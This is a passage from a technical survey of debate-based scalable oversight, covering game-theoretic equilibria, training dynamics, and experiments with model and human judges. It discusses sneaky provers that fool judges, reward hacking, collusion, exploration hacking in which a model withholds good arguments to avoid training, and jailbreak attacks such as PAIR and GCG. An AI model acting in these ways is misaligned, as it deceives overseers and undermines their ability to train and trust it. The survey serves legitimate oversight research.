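Each step now multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 0.9901, so the distance shrinks to 61% of its previous value every 100 steps. Each player reacts to where its opponent is heading, which turns the outward spiral into an inward one.

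Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the trial step. They predict the next gradient by doubling the current one and subtracting the previous one. With the same step size, the distance shrinks to about 60% of its value every 100 steps. Milionis and colleagues list both approaches among those that provably converge to Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. The proofs rely on payoffs with a simple mathematical structure, which the payoffs of neural networks usually lack.

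A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can also stop the cycling, but it changes where training settles. Suppose each player in the $xy$ game has its payoff reduced by 0.05 times its squared distance from a reference value, with references $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. Training then spirals inwards, again by a factor of 0.61 every 100 steps, but settles about 0.1 away from the true equilibrium. Debaters trained with such a penalty could therefore settle on policies that an opponent can still exploit.

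### Games as large as a debate

Most no-regret methods keep a running total for every action, which is impossible when the actions are all the things a debater might say. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) estimated that a debate has perhaps $2^{1000}$ strategies and said that even this might be too low.

Chen, Hazan and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an AI system as an oracle that finds a best response to everything the opponent has done so far. An exact oracle is not enough, because in matching pennies a player who always plays the best response to the past is predictable, and an opponent who anticipates each choice can win every round. For general games with $N$ actions, a method with limited computing time can have total regret of order $\sqrt{N}$, which here is about $2^{500}$.

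A smooth oracle adds random noise to each action's total before choosing the best one. The noise matters little when one action is clearly better, but makes the choice unpredictable when several are close. With this oracle, a known method has total regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ after $T$ rounds, so regret per round is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T}}.$$

For $N = 2^{1000}$, $\ln N$ is only 693. If we ignore constant factors, reducing regret to 0.05 takes about 280,000 rounds, each with one oracle call.

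The main contribution of Chen and colleagues is a method that also limits internal regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular action with another every time it occurred. If both players have low internal regret, their average joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium. But in a huge game, low internal regret alone doesn't show that a player is playing well. A debater that utters random sentences has almost no internal regret, because it repeats each sentence so rarely that replacing one with another would gain it almost nothing. The method therefore keeps both kinds of regret low.

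This algorithm needs much more computation, because each round makes roughly $T \ln(T/\delta)$ calls to the oracle, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $T = 280{,}000$ rounds, it makes more than a trillion calls in total. Hazan described the algorithm as "not yet practical". A zero-sum debate does not need it, since low ordinary regret already gives the guarantees above. It could matter more for debaters with partly shared rewards, but correlated equilibrium still allows them to collude.

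The theory also assumes that the oracle finds the best possible argument. If a language model's search misses the honest argument, low regret relative to the arguments it did find is not evidence of honesty.

### A slow leader and a fast follower

Training can also approach a Stackelberg equilibrium directly, by letting the follower learn much faster than the leader. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez et al., 2019) analyses this method. The leader's step size becomes negligible compared with the follower's, so the follower has already reached its best response each time the leader takes a step.

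In the $xy$ game, let $x$ be the leader and restrict $y$ to values between −1 and 1. The follower always jumps to 1 when $x$ is positive and to −1 when $x$ is negative. With steps of size 0.1, the leader moves towards 0 and then stays within 0.1 of it, while the follower keeps switching between the extremes. The leader's last policy is therefore close to its equilibrium policy, but the follower's last policy is useless on its own. This suits prover-estimator debate, where the recommended training updates the estimator more often than the prover, and people would use the prover's answers.

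The leader may also need to anticipate how the follower will react. Suppose the leader minimises $L_1(x,y)$, the follower minimises $L_2(x,y)$, and $r(x)$ is the follower's best response. The leader's loss changes with $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx} L_1\big(x,r(x)\big) = \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial y}\, r'(x), \qquad r'(x) = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_2}{\partial y^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L_2}{\partial y\,\partial x}.$$

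Ordinary gradient training uses only the first term, $\partial L_1/\partial x$. This is enough in a zero-sum game, where the term with $r'(x)$ disappears because $L_1 = -L_2$ and the follower's gradient is zero at a smooth best response. In other games, leaving that term out can lose the whole benefit of leading.

The trust-or-check game shows how much this can matter. Let the judge lead with checking rate $p$. The agent gains $2p-1$ by being honest instead of cheating, and suppose it responds smoothly, being honest with probability

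$$h(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p-1)/0.1}}.$$

The judge's payoff is $h(3-p) + (1-h)p$. Ordinary gradient training treats the agent's honesty rate $h$ as fixed, so the gradient with respect to the judge's checking rate $p$ is $1-2h$. The judge therefore checks less whenever the agent is honest more than half the time, and training settles at $p = 1/2$, where the agent cheats half the time. The judge gets 1.5, its Nash payoff, even though it learns slowly and the agent always responds fully to its checking rate.

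The missing term is $h'(p)(3-2p)$, the value of the extra honesty that more checking produces. With this term included, training settles at a checking rate of about 67.5%. The agent is then honest 97% of the time, and the judge gets about 2.28. The judge needs to check well over half the time because this agent responds gradually, instead of switching to honesty as soon as the rate passes one half.

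Hammond and Adam-Day give the corresponding update for a judge and a prover and explain why it is impractical for large models. It requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the prover, which means $10^{18}$ entries for a prover with a billion parameters. LOLA, a method that needs less computation, replaces the inverse with the prover's step size, so the judge anticipates only the prover's next update. LOLA may fail to converge, but a blend of LOLA and another method converges near certain stable points. Even the full update leads only to the neighbourhood of a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

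### When networks have only local equilibria, or none

At a local equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another policy within some limited region. We can expect little more from gradient methods, because they only use the effect of small changes to a network's weights. But the safety proofs compare a debater's policy with the honest policy, which may be very different. A debater might lie in a way that no small change would improve, although telling the truth throughout would earn more. The proofs don't cover this debater, even if training has converged perfectly.

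A game between networks may also have no equilibrium of even the local kind. Let $x$ and $y$ each range from −1 to 1, with one player minimising and the other maximising

$$f(x,y) = xy - 0.05x^2 + 0.05y^2.$$

Because of the added terms, for any fixed $y$ the minimising player can lower $f$ by moving $x$ away from an intermediate value in at least one direction. The same argument applies to the maximising player, so any local equilibrium would have to be at a corner. But at a corner where $x$ and $y$ have the same sign, the minimising player gains by moving $x$ towards zero, and where they have opposite signs, the maximising player gains by moving $y$ towards zero, so no local equilibrium exists.

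Randomising over values of $x$ and $y$ would restore an equilibrium, as mixing does in matching pennies. Gidel and colleagues showed that, for a broad class of zero-sum games, a large enough network can closely approximate such a mixture. But a laboratory that trains networks of a fixed size cannot assume that they are large enough.

### Which guarantee to ask for

Cycling does not by itself defeat the case for debate with a fixed judge, since an honest policy that works against every opponent gives a guarantee over the whole of training. Prover-estimator debate is harder, because its estimator has to respond to a particular prover. But a similar argument works if the estimator is always within $\alpha$ of a best response. Let $R$ be the prover's regret and $\bar w$ the average share of questions that it answers wrongly during training. Honesty would have earned the prover at least $(1-2\epsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$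 against every estimator it met, and its actual average payoff was at most $(1-\bar w)/\rho^{d+1} + \eta + \alpha$. Therefore

$$\bar w \le 2\epsilon + (\eta + \alpha + R)\,\rho^{d+1}.$$

This bound has the same form as the one in the equilibrium theorem but does not require the prover to settle. However, the regret $R$ is hard to make small enough. In the example with $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, it has to be about 0.00004. By the formula for very large games, that would take more than 400 billion rounds with $2^{1000}$ actions. It is also unclear whether training can achieve both conditions together, because low regret against an estimator that always responds may require the prover to randomise, and the paper's proof covers only provers that do not.

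The prover-verifier results instead require the judge to lead. If a laboratory freezes the judge, a single prover faces an ordinary optimisation problem, with no opponent whose learning could cause a cycle, though it may still get stuck at a poor local solution. Two debaters would still be playing a game against each other, so their training can cycle even when the judge is frozen.

A laboratory can also test its trained models directly instead of relying on a theorem about convergence. If a strong search finds no profitable deviation from the final policies, the guarantees for approximate equilibria apply to them, however erratic the training was. To look for regret, the laboratory could train a separate debater to follow the honest policy and run it against saved opponents from throughout training. If this debater would have earned clearly more than the original one did, training failed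 to find a better policy, even if every loss curve is flat. A lower payoff would be ambiguous, because the separate debater may follow the honest policy poorly.

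## Training experiments: which equilibrium, if any, trained agents approached

Nobody can compute the equilibrium of a game between large networks, so researchers have relied on indirect signs of whether trained agents approach it, mainly how hard the judge is to fool after training. Their experiments began with very small networks and later moved to language models.

### Attacking a frozen judge

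In 2021, Anil and colleagues trained small networks toward a Nash equilibrium in a larger version of the coin game. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one of sixteen symbols. One symbol is available only when the bit is 1 and another only when it is 0, so each proves the bit. The prover can send the other fourteen with either bit. The judge took five gradient steps for every one by the prover, and after about 400 iterations it had learned to answer "1" only when the prover proved it. The slower prover did not start to withhold proof as a leader would, because its updates did not account for how the judge would react.

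A judge can reach high accuracy during training without checking proofs, if the prover has a habit that reveals its false claims and the judge learns to detect it. Anil and colleagues therefore attacked the frozen judge, both with a prover that trained further and with directly optimised messages. Under both attacks, the judge still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one.

For comparison, they trained another judge with a cooperative prover, whose objective was always for the judge to be right. This judge also accepted every true claim, but once the prover became adversarial, it accepted every false one too. Anil and colleagues report a precision of 0.0 for this judge and 1.0 for the first. These figures must be specificity, the term in their captions, which is the share of false claims that a judge rejects. A judge that accepts every true claim cannot have zero precision,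 because some of the claims it accepts are true.

The cooperative players may well have reached an equilibrium of their own game. But in that game they can use the seventh symbol, for example, to mean "1", even though the prover can also send it when the bit is 0. The judge needs to insist on proof only if the prover has a reason to lie.

In a second task, each small image contained a red or a blue plus sign. The judge could look at only part of an image, and the prover advised it where to look. The frozen judge scored 1.0 against a prover that was trained further and 0.99 against optimised messages, while the cooperative judge scored 0 on both. When its claim was false, the prover pointed to the most convincing patch it could find, and the judge rejected it.

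This test comes close to checking for a judge-led Stackelberg equilibrium. The attack approximates a best response to the judge's policy, but a full check would normally also require training and attacking every alternative judge to make sure none does better. Anil and colleagues could skip this step because no judge can do better than one that makes no errors under attack. If the judge had scored 80%, the test would not have shown whether a different policy could score higher.

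The result also depends on the strength of the attack. A tester can try all sixteen symbols but not every possible image or text, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the judge would accept.

### A judge trained on its past opponents

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they trained the judge and then the prover. They reset all models to their original weights before the next round, so only the judge's training data, which consisted of earlier provers' solutions, carried over.

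The judge therefore learned to respond to its past opponents, which left it vulnerable to new ones. In the first few rounds, Kirchner and colleagues ended the round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. The judge still had strong reason to change its policy at that point, so those rounds did not end in an equilibrium.

The judge did become harder to beat, since the sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds. This could have been a side effect of using one network for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers only to attack. They tried three rewards for these attackers, with up to 8,000 training steps each. No attack succeeded after the first round when the judge had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, but two of the three kept succeeding until round 4 when it had a thousandth.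 An attacker trained for longer might have beaten the larger judge too.

The helpful prover's accuracy also rose over the rounds, though it stayed below that of a prover rewarded only for correct answers. Training became unstable when the judge had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a similar model can more easily simulate the judge's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have changed both results.

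Kirchner and colleagues' experiments with other rewards are evidence against reading the growing robustness as progress towards the judge-led equilibrium in their theorem. Under the reward that fits the theorem most closely, the number of steps needed to beat the judge fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the judge could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

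Another reward depended only on the judge's score, not on whether the solution was correct. Judges generally became harder to exploit under this reward too, even though it violates the theorem's conditions. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, and they describe their goal as an approximate local equilibrium.

### Judges that learned to reject

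Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on two tasks. In the first, the judge had to decide whether two small networks of points had the same structure, and each agent learned from its own rewards. The judge became almost perfect when it could question a single prover. It did not improve under debate, with two provers, or when the prover could only send one message. With a single message, the judge cannot ask the prover to match a random point. With two provers, the judge could have asked either of them, but Hammond and Adam-Day found that this was harder for the agents to learn, so a more powerful protocol can have a good equilibrium that training fails to find.

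The second task was closer to code review. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and the larger GPT-4o acted as the prover. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Training ran for eight rounds of expert iteration, a method that samples many exchanges, keeps the successful ones and fine-tunes the models on them.

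Every protocol did better than a judge trained alone. The two best were Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocols with one and two provers, which raised accuracy by about 11%. Because their theorem concerns worst cases, they also had the judge assess each program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. The two-prover protocol did best on this measure.

The judge in the debate protocol and the judge trained alone both drifted towards rejecting almost everything. Both had started out reluctant to accept, and expert iteration trained them only on exchanges in which the judge's verdict was right. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones, and half of all programs are correct. Out of 200 programs, it rightly accepts 30 and rightly rejects 90. Three quarters of the examples it then learns from are rejections, although only half the programs are buggy.

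As a remedy, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the judge's verdict with the true one in some exchanges, and gradually changed the share of these exchanges during training. This greatly reduced the drift and improved every protocol's worst-case performance, especially debate's, but had little effect on the protocols' average accuracy. The baseline, a judge trained alone, became much more accurate, so part of the original 11% gain was due to the baseline's poor training.

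The judge trained alone, without a prover, also drifted toward rejecting everything, and the selection of training data is enough to explain the drift. Because rejecting everything looks like the bad Nash equilibrium in which the judge ignores the prover, running the same training without an opponent is a useful control before attributing a bad outcome to the game.

### Noise without training

Chen and colleagues tried out the idea, from their theory of large games, that noise helps players who respond to the past. They did not train any weights. Two copies of GPT-3.5, an old model, debated 100 reading-comprehension questions, and a third copy, which could not see the text, acted as judge. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge told the debaters how likely it considered each answer.

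Chen and colleagues tested three variations: adding noise to these probabilities, letting the debaters choose their words with some randomness, and doing both. The judge picked the correct answer most often when they did both. The improvement over debates without noise was statistically significant in a one-tailed test ($p = 0.045$), but it would not be significant after a common correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

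The experiment is also weak evidence about equilibrium, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how much either debater could have gained from a better policy. They ran only five rounds, while a large game would need hundreds of thousands, judging by their regret bound. A simpler explanation for the result is that varied arguments gave this judge more to base a decision on.

### An attacker and a defender that learn together

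Most of these experiments trained the players in turns, but *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) updates two language models, an attacker and a defender, at every step. The attacker rephrases a harmful or harmless request. The defender sees only the new wording, and should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. A third model, the judge, picks the better response in each pair it compares.

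An earlier method, Self-RedTeam, treats attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which one model plays both roles. Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker's and defender's interests are not really opposed. If the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, which is neither helpful nor a good way to deflect a request. The defender would then get little practice against real attacks. So they reward the attacker when the defender mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one or the reverse. The game is no longer zero-sum, because nonsense is bad for both players.

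They also argue that the game has only one Nash equilibrium if the players can choose their response to each input separately. The game penalizes each player for moving away from its original model, so the defender has a single best response to each prompt, whatever the attacker's policy, and the attacker has a single best policy against that defender.

However, the argument lets the defender's response depend on the original request and on whether it is harmful, and the defender sees neither during training. Suppose the attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same ambiguous prompt. The defender should probably help if nine in ten such prompts come from harmless requests, and refuse if nine in ten come from harmful ones, so its best response depends on the attacker's policy. The equilibrium may still be unique, but this argument does not prove it.

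After training, Paulus and colleagues attacked the finished defenders. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against one seven-billion-parameter model.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (readable prompts) | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP (readable prompts) | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG (unreadable strings) | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
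| Their own trained attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

The defender resists readable attacks much better than before, including two kinds it did not train against. Against unreadable strings it does no better than Self-RedTeam. The penalty kept the training attacker close to ordinary language, so the defender never had to learn a response to such strings. Paulus and colleagues would leave them to a separate filter. Even if training reached an equilibrium, it applies only to attackers that write readable prompts.

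The table does not show that dropping the zero-sum reward caused the improvement, because the new method also uses separate models for the two roles and compares responses instead of scoring them. Some models also became less helpful as they became safer. In one test, a defender based on Llama helped with 69.9% of harmless requests after training, compared with 98.8% before.

During training, both sides adapt at once, so Nash equilibrium is a suitable solution concept. After a company releases the defender, the defender's weights are fixed and attackers respond to them, which makes the defender a Stackelberg leader. This would make little difference in a zero-sum game, but this game is not zero-sum, so the best defender to release could differ from the one in the Nash equilibrium.

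### Debate training in 2026

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) returns to a fixed judge, training a strong model on rewards from a weaker, frozen one without reference answers. Its main finding is that debate training reduces reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the judge. Earlier work by Lang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the weak model on material from strong debaters, so the judge changed in response to the debaters. With a frozen judge, less reward hacking is good for oversight whether or not the debaters settle into an equilibrium.

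*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) rewards one model for correct final answers and trains it to weigh up conflicting answers before it takes part in group discussions. No player in this kind of "debate" gains from another's mistake. Training is an ordinary optimisation problem, so higher accuracy would not be evidence about the equilibrium of an adversarial debate.

Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate failed and used altered rewards, but it is still the closest attempt to train agents towards the equilibrium of a specific debate theorem.

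### Matching the test to the solution concept

Freezing one player and retraining another can show whether training stopped far from equilibrium, but the right version of the test depends on the solution concept.

| Concept | What to retrain | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | A new opponent against the frozen debater | The debater's payoff falls below the game's value |
| Nash | Each player in turn, with the others frozen | The retrained player gains |
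| Stackelberg | The follower against the frozen leader, then against alternative leaders | The follower gains, or another leader ends up with more |
| Correlated | One player that still sees its signal, with the other frozen | The player gains by disobeying the signal |

The Nash test can wrongly reject a Stackelberg leader's strategy. In the trust-or-check game, a judge committed to checking 51% of the time faces an honest agent and earns 2.49. If a laboratory froze the agent and retrained the judge, the judge would stop checking and earn 3. The gain of 0.51 means the arrangement would fail the Nash test, even though it works well because the judge cannot make that change.

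The full Stackelberg test requires training a new follower for each alternative leader, so in practice a laboratory can try only a few alternatives. If the leader already has a perfect score, the laboratory doesn't need to try any, because none could score higher.

Comparing payoffs with a threshold can avoid some of this work if the game's value is known from theory. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover can guarantee itself a known minimum payoff, but the minimum is so small that measuring it takes millions of debates. In ordinary symmetric debate the value is an even split, so the debaters' record against each other is uninformative. It is more useful to train a new opponent against a frozen debater. If the opponent wins 55% of debates, the frozen debater is exploitable by at least about five percentage points. With 900 debates the standard error is about 1.7 points, so a five-point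 gap would be about three standard errors. Training a strong enough opponent takes the most resources.

### What a safety case would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) discusses what evidence a developer would need before relying on an equilibrium. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote this one mainly for prover-estimator debate. One of the safety case's central claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither player could do much better with any other policy, however different.

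UK AISI divides this claim into three parts. The first is that models of realistic size can play such an equilibrium, and a developer would have to prove this mathematically.

The second is that training has reached a local equilibrium. UK AISI suggests looking for diminishing returns from further training and checking that the outputs look reasonable. But in a symmetric debate, win rates can stay flat while both debaters are still improving. Playing later versions against earlier ones would reveal improvement, but debaters that merely cycle through strategies could also beat their recent predecessors.

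The third claim, that the local equilibrium is also global, has the least evidence behind it. UK AISI notes that efficient algorithms can solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as tables, but accepts that this is weak evidence about neural networks. It has no good evidence that gradient descent will avoid poor local solutions. Its main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward policies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. UK AISI says its choice of this as the main failure is "mostly a hunch".

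Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model actually tries. Suppose a debater would produce a winning counterargument once in a million debates, and training lasts for 100,000. The chance that the argument ever appears is

$$1 - (1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about one in ten. In the other nine runs, the reward curve levels off just as it would if no such argument existed. A freeze-and-retrain test has the same weakness if the retrained opponent starts from a model that also avoids the argument.

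UK AISI therefore asks for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model is not losing much reward by leaving policies untried. It suggests, among other things, keeping the prover, Alice, fixed and training the estimator, Bob, further. If Alice's reward does not fall much, UK AISI would count this as evidence that Alice was not exploration hacking. In a zero-sum game, however, this test mainly shows whether Bob had missed a better reply. To find out whether Alice had missed a better policy, a laboratory would also have to train alternative provers and let Bob respond to each.

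UK AISI also suggests sampling many arguments from a model that the laboratory trusts and picking the best one. If it beats the trained debater's argument, the debater has missed something. This gives only a lower bound on what the debater missed, since a weaker trusted model may not find the arguments that matter. Two other proposals are to train a separate model to predict the returns from further exploration, and to study models deliberately trained to explore badly. UK AISI expects that a solution will need new techniques for examining the model's internals, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees.

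UK AISI still prefers this problem to detecting whether a model is scheming, because "is the model giving up reward?" is a more precise question. But the answer is useful only if truthful answers earn more reward. When provers were rewarded only for convincing the judge, Kirchner and colleagues could continue each round until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Those provers explored well enough to find the judge's weaknesses, and would probably have found them sooner if they had explored better.

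Even a global equilibrium would cover only the kinds of question that appear in training. UK AISI would therefore keep running debates and retraining the system while it is in use, so that its incentives stay the same when its tasks change. The system would still make some mistakes before each update could correct them, so UK AISI limits the argument to settings where a few mistakes cannot cause serious harm.

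## Studies with human judges: do people act as the solution concepts assume?

In the training experiments, the judge was a model. When the judge is a person, each solution concept depends on an assumption about her behaviour. Minimax and Nash agree for the debaters if she follows a fixed rule. If she counts as a player, a Nash equilibrium requires her verdicts to be a best response to the debaters' policies. A judge-led Stackelberg equilibrium requires her to keep to a rule she chose in advance. Most studies with human judges aim to measure whether debate makes people more accurate, but their designs and error records are also relevant to these assumptions.

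A fixed rule does not require a consistent or unbiased person. Suppose a laboratory draws a judge at random from a pool of $K$ people, and judge $k$ picks debater 1 with probability $w_k(x,y)$ when the debaters use policies $x$ and $y$. Debater 1's chance of winning is then

$$w(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x,y),$$

and debater 2's chance is $1-w(x,y)$. The game is still zero-sum, however tired or divided the judges are, so minimax and Nash still give the same answer. The argument fails only if the functions $w_k$ change as the judges learn what the debaters tend to do.

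### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Much of the human evidence comes from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues used it for one-turn and two-turn debates in which people argued both sides before a human judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges but let them question the debaters between rounds. In this setup, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4.

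Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Some judges also ended the exchange too early.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the interface marked which quotations appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, kept 21 after a trial phase and collected 953 judgements on 47 questions. The judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate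 test without a transcript, they were right 60% of the time.

These judges had little chance to adapt. Khan and colleagues showed them the correct answers to 24 practice questions but gave no feedback afterwards, to reduce learning. They also assigned each consultant's side at random. If every judge had been given equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, a judge who had just agreed with several would have had reason to distrust the next. The experiment therefore resembles the fixed-rule setting by design. It can't show whether people would learn to play a best response over months of work, as a code reviewer might after finding out which approved changes caused failures.

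A judge also has to understand what earns her the most. During training, Khan and colleagues scored the judges' stated confidence with a quadratic rule, which rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer, and her penalty is the squared distance between her stated confidence in that answer and the truth, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is

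$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21.$$

If she says 95%, it is about 0.27. Yet many judges believed they should always state the highest confidence allowed. Khan and colleagues removed the score, told the judges to aim for accurate confidence and had them practise with a calibration game. In the main experiment, debate judges were slightly underconfident. An underconfident judge still picks the answer she thinks more likely, so this error affects the debaters only if their rewards depend on her stated confidence.

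Judges in this experiment were told to trust only verified quotations, which was the closest the experiment came to testing commitment. In an earlier survey, 81% of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. But software verified the quotations, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how often people broke the rule. A proper test of commitment would ask judges to choose a standard of proof in advance and would then show them cases in which they would like to make an exception.

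Khan and colleagues also read the transcript behind every wrong verdict. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. She could not tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence or had none. In another 14%, the judge accepted the consultant's answer without plausible evidence.

In debates, the most common problem behind wrong verdicts was the honest debater's poor choice of quotations, which occurred in 67% of them. The judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and had made an invalid logical step in 2%. An error could have several causes. These debaters were clearly not at an equilibrium, since the honest side often had a better argument available. The judges' 88% accuracy is therefore specific to these debaters, and could rise or fall if both sides learned to argue better.

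### Prior beliefs and confidence

Obscure science-fiction stories are convenient for experiments because few people have views about their plots, but in many real disputes people already have views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, which made them more likely to accept a related false claim. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides for three rounds without knowing what the judge believed.

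Judges in the main debate condition were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a significant improvement. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, which makes the contrast between them less secure. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap in final accuracy is only slightly larger than its standard error of 7.6 points. Two further groups judged debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. The average gain across the three debate groups was about ten points.

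*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy.

These results suggest that people use what debaters tell them, even when they start with the wrong belief. This is a weaker condition than playing a best response. A best-responding judge would weigh each argument by how likely an honest or a dishonest debater is to make it, so she would need to know the debaters' policies. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, each person judged only one debate and so could not learn those policies from experience.

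Confident verdicts were more often correct in both experiments. Carro and colleagues found that judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy to 94% by keeping only the 65% of verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75%. The two scales are not quite comparable, because Khan and colleagues asked for probabilities while Carro and colleagues asked how confident people felt. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who began with low confidence improved by about four points more than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

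A judge who accepts a wrong answer may still be playing a best response. In the trust-or-check game, a judge should trust whenever the agent is honest more than half the time, even though she will sometimes accept bad work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people in a similar position, who check answers from an AI system that they know is usually but not always right. In one of its two experiments, everyone could research the answers online, and one group also received research guidance from the model that wrote the answers. To tell bias from a sensible decision to save effort, an experimenter would need to know how much effort checking takes and how much the judge loses from a mistake.

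### Speaking order and length

Khan et al. and Carro et al. had the debaters speak simultaneously within each round. Carro et al. chose this format because earlier work had found that turn-by-turn debate can favour the second speaker. Michael et al. used simultaneous opening statements, after which the debaters took turns. None of these human studies compares the two formats directly, so they don't show whether people favour an AI debater that gets the last word.

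Kenton and colleagues made the comparison with model judges. They ran three-round debates in which the second debater either spoke at the same time as the first or saw the first debater's latest argument before replying. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this bias, however. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 70% of the time when it speaks first. If the order is random, her average is 80%, which could equal her accuracy in simultaneous debate. But a dishonest debater's chance of winning would triple, from 10% to 30%, when it spoke second instead of first. An experiment with people should therefore record how often each speaker wins as well as how often the judge is right. Kenton and colleagues' debaters were following prompts, whereas debaters trained to win might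 learn to save their best argument for a final speech that nobody can answer.

Speaking order is separate from the position in which an answer is displayed. Khan and colleagues found that whether an answer appeared first or second hardly affected people who had a transcript, and affected people without one somewhat more. Some of the model judges had a much stronger position bias.

Model judges also favoured longer arguments. Khan and colleagues tested human judges on debates with 80 to 110 words per argument and on debates with 300 to 350. Accuracy in non-interactive debates stayed between 86% and 92% across their main series of experiments, including this one. But both debaters had the same word limit, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would favour the longer of two unequal arguments. Letting judges ask questions didn't change their accuracy in debate, even though it allowed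 them to steer the debaters towards points they were unsure about.

### Provers that learned from a stand-in judge

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so a laboratory may train its agents against a model judge and show people only the results. Kirchner and colleagues tested this approach with the provers from their school mathematics game, giving people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct.

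The researchers first trained a prover only to reach correct answers, without a judge. Its answers improved, but people became slower and less accurate at checking its solutions, especially on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Training with the small model judge, by contrast, made people more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. People became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, although they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. Kirchner and colleagues describe the sneaky-prover test as a pilot study with design flaws, so the decline is less certain than the improvement.

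Both provers had adapted to the model judge, not to these people. In game-theoretic terms, they were the model's followers, and the people saw their output without taking part in the game. The effect on human accuracy therefore depends on how far the features that affect the model's judgments also make the output clear or convincing to people.

The sneaky prover's effect could arise simply from an overlap between people's mistakes and the model judge's. Suppose the model misses 10% of flaws, and people miss 46% of those and 6% of the rest. People then miss 10% of flaws overall, since $0.1 \times 0.46 + 0.9 \times 0.06 = 0.10$. A prover that learns to fool the model will keep only the flaws that the model misses, so people will miss 46% of its flaws, although it has never received a human verdict.

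The same overlap helps the helpful prover, because solutions that are easy for the model to check also tend to be easy for people to check. But any guarantee of soundness covers only the model's verdicts. If people have weaknesses that the model lacks, training against the model gives the prover no reason to either exploit or avoid them.

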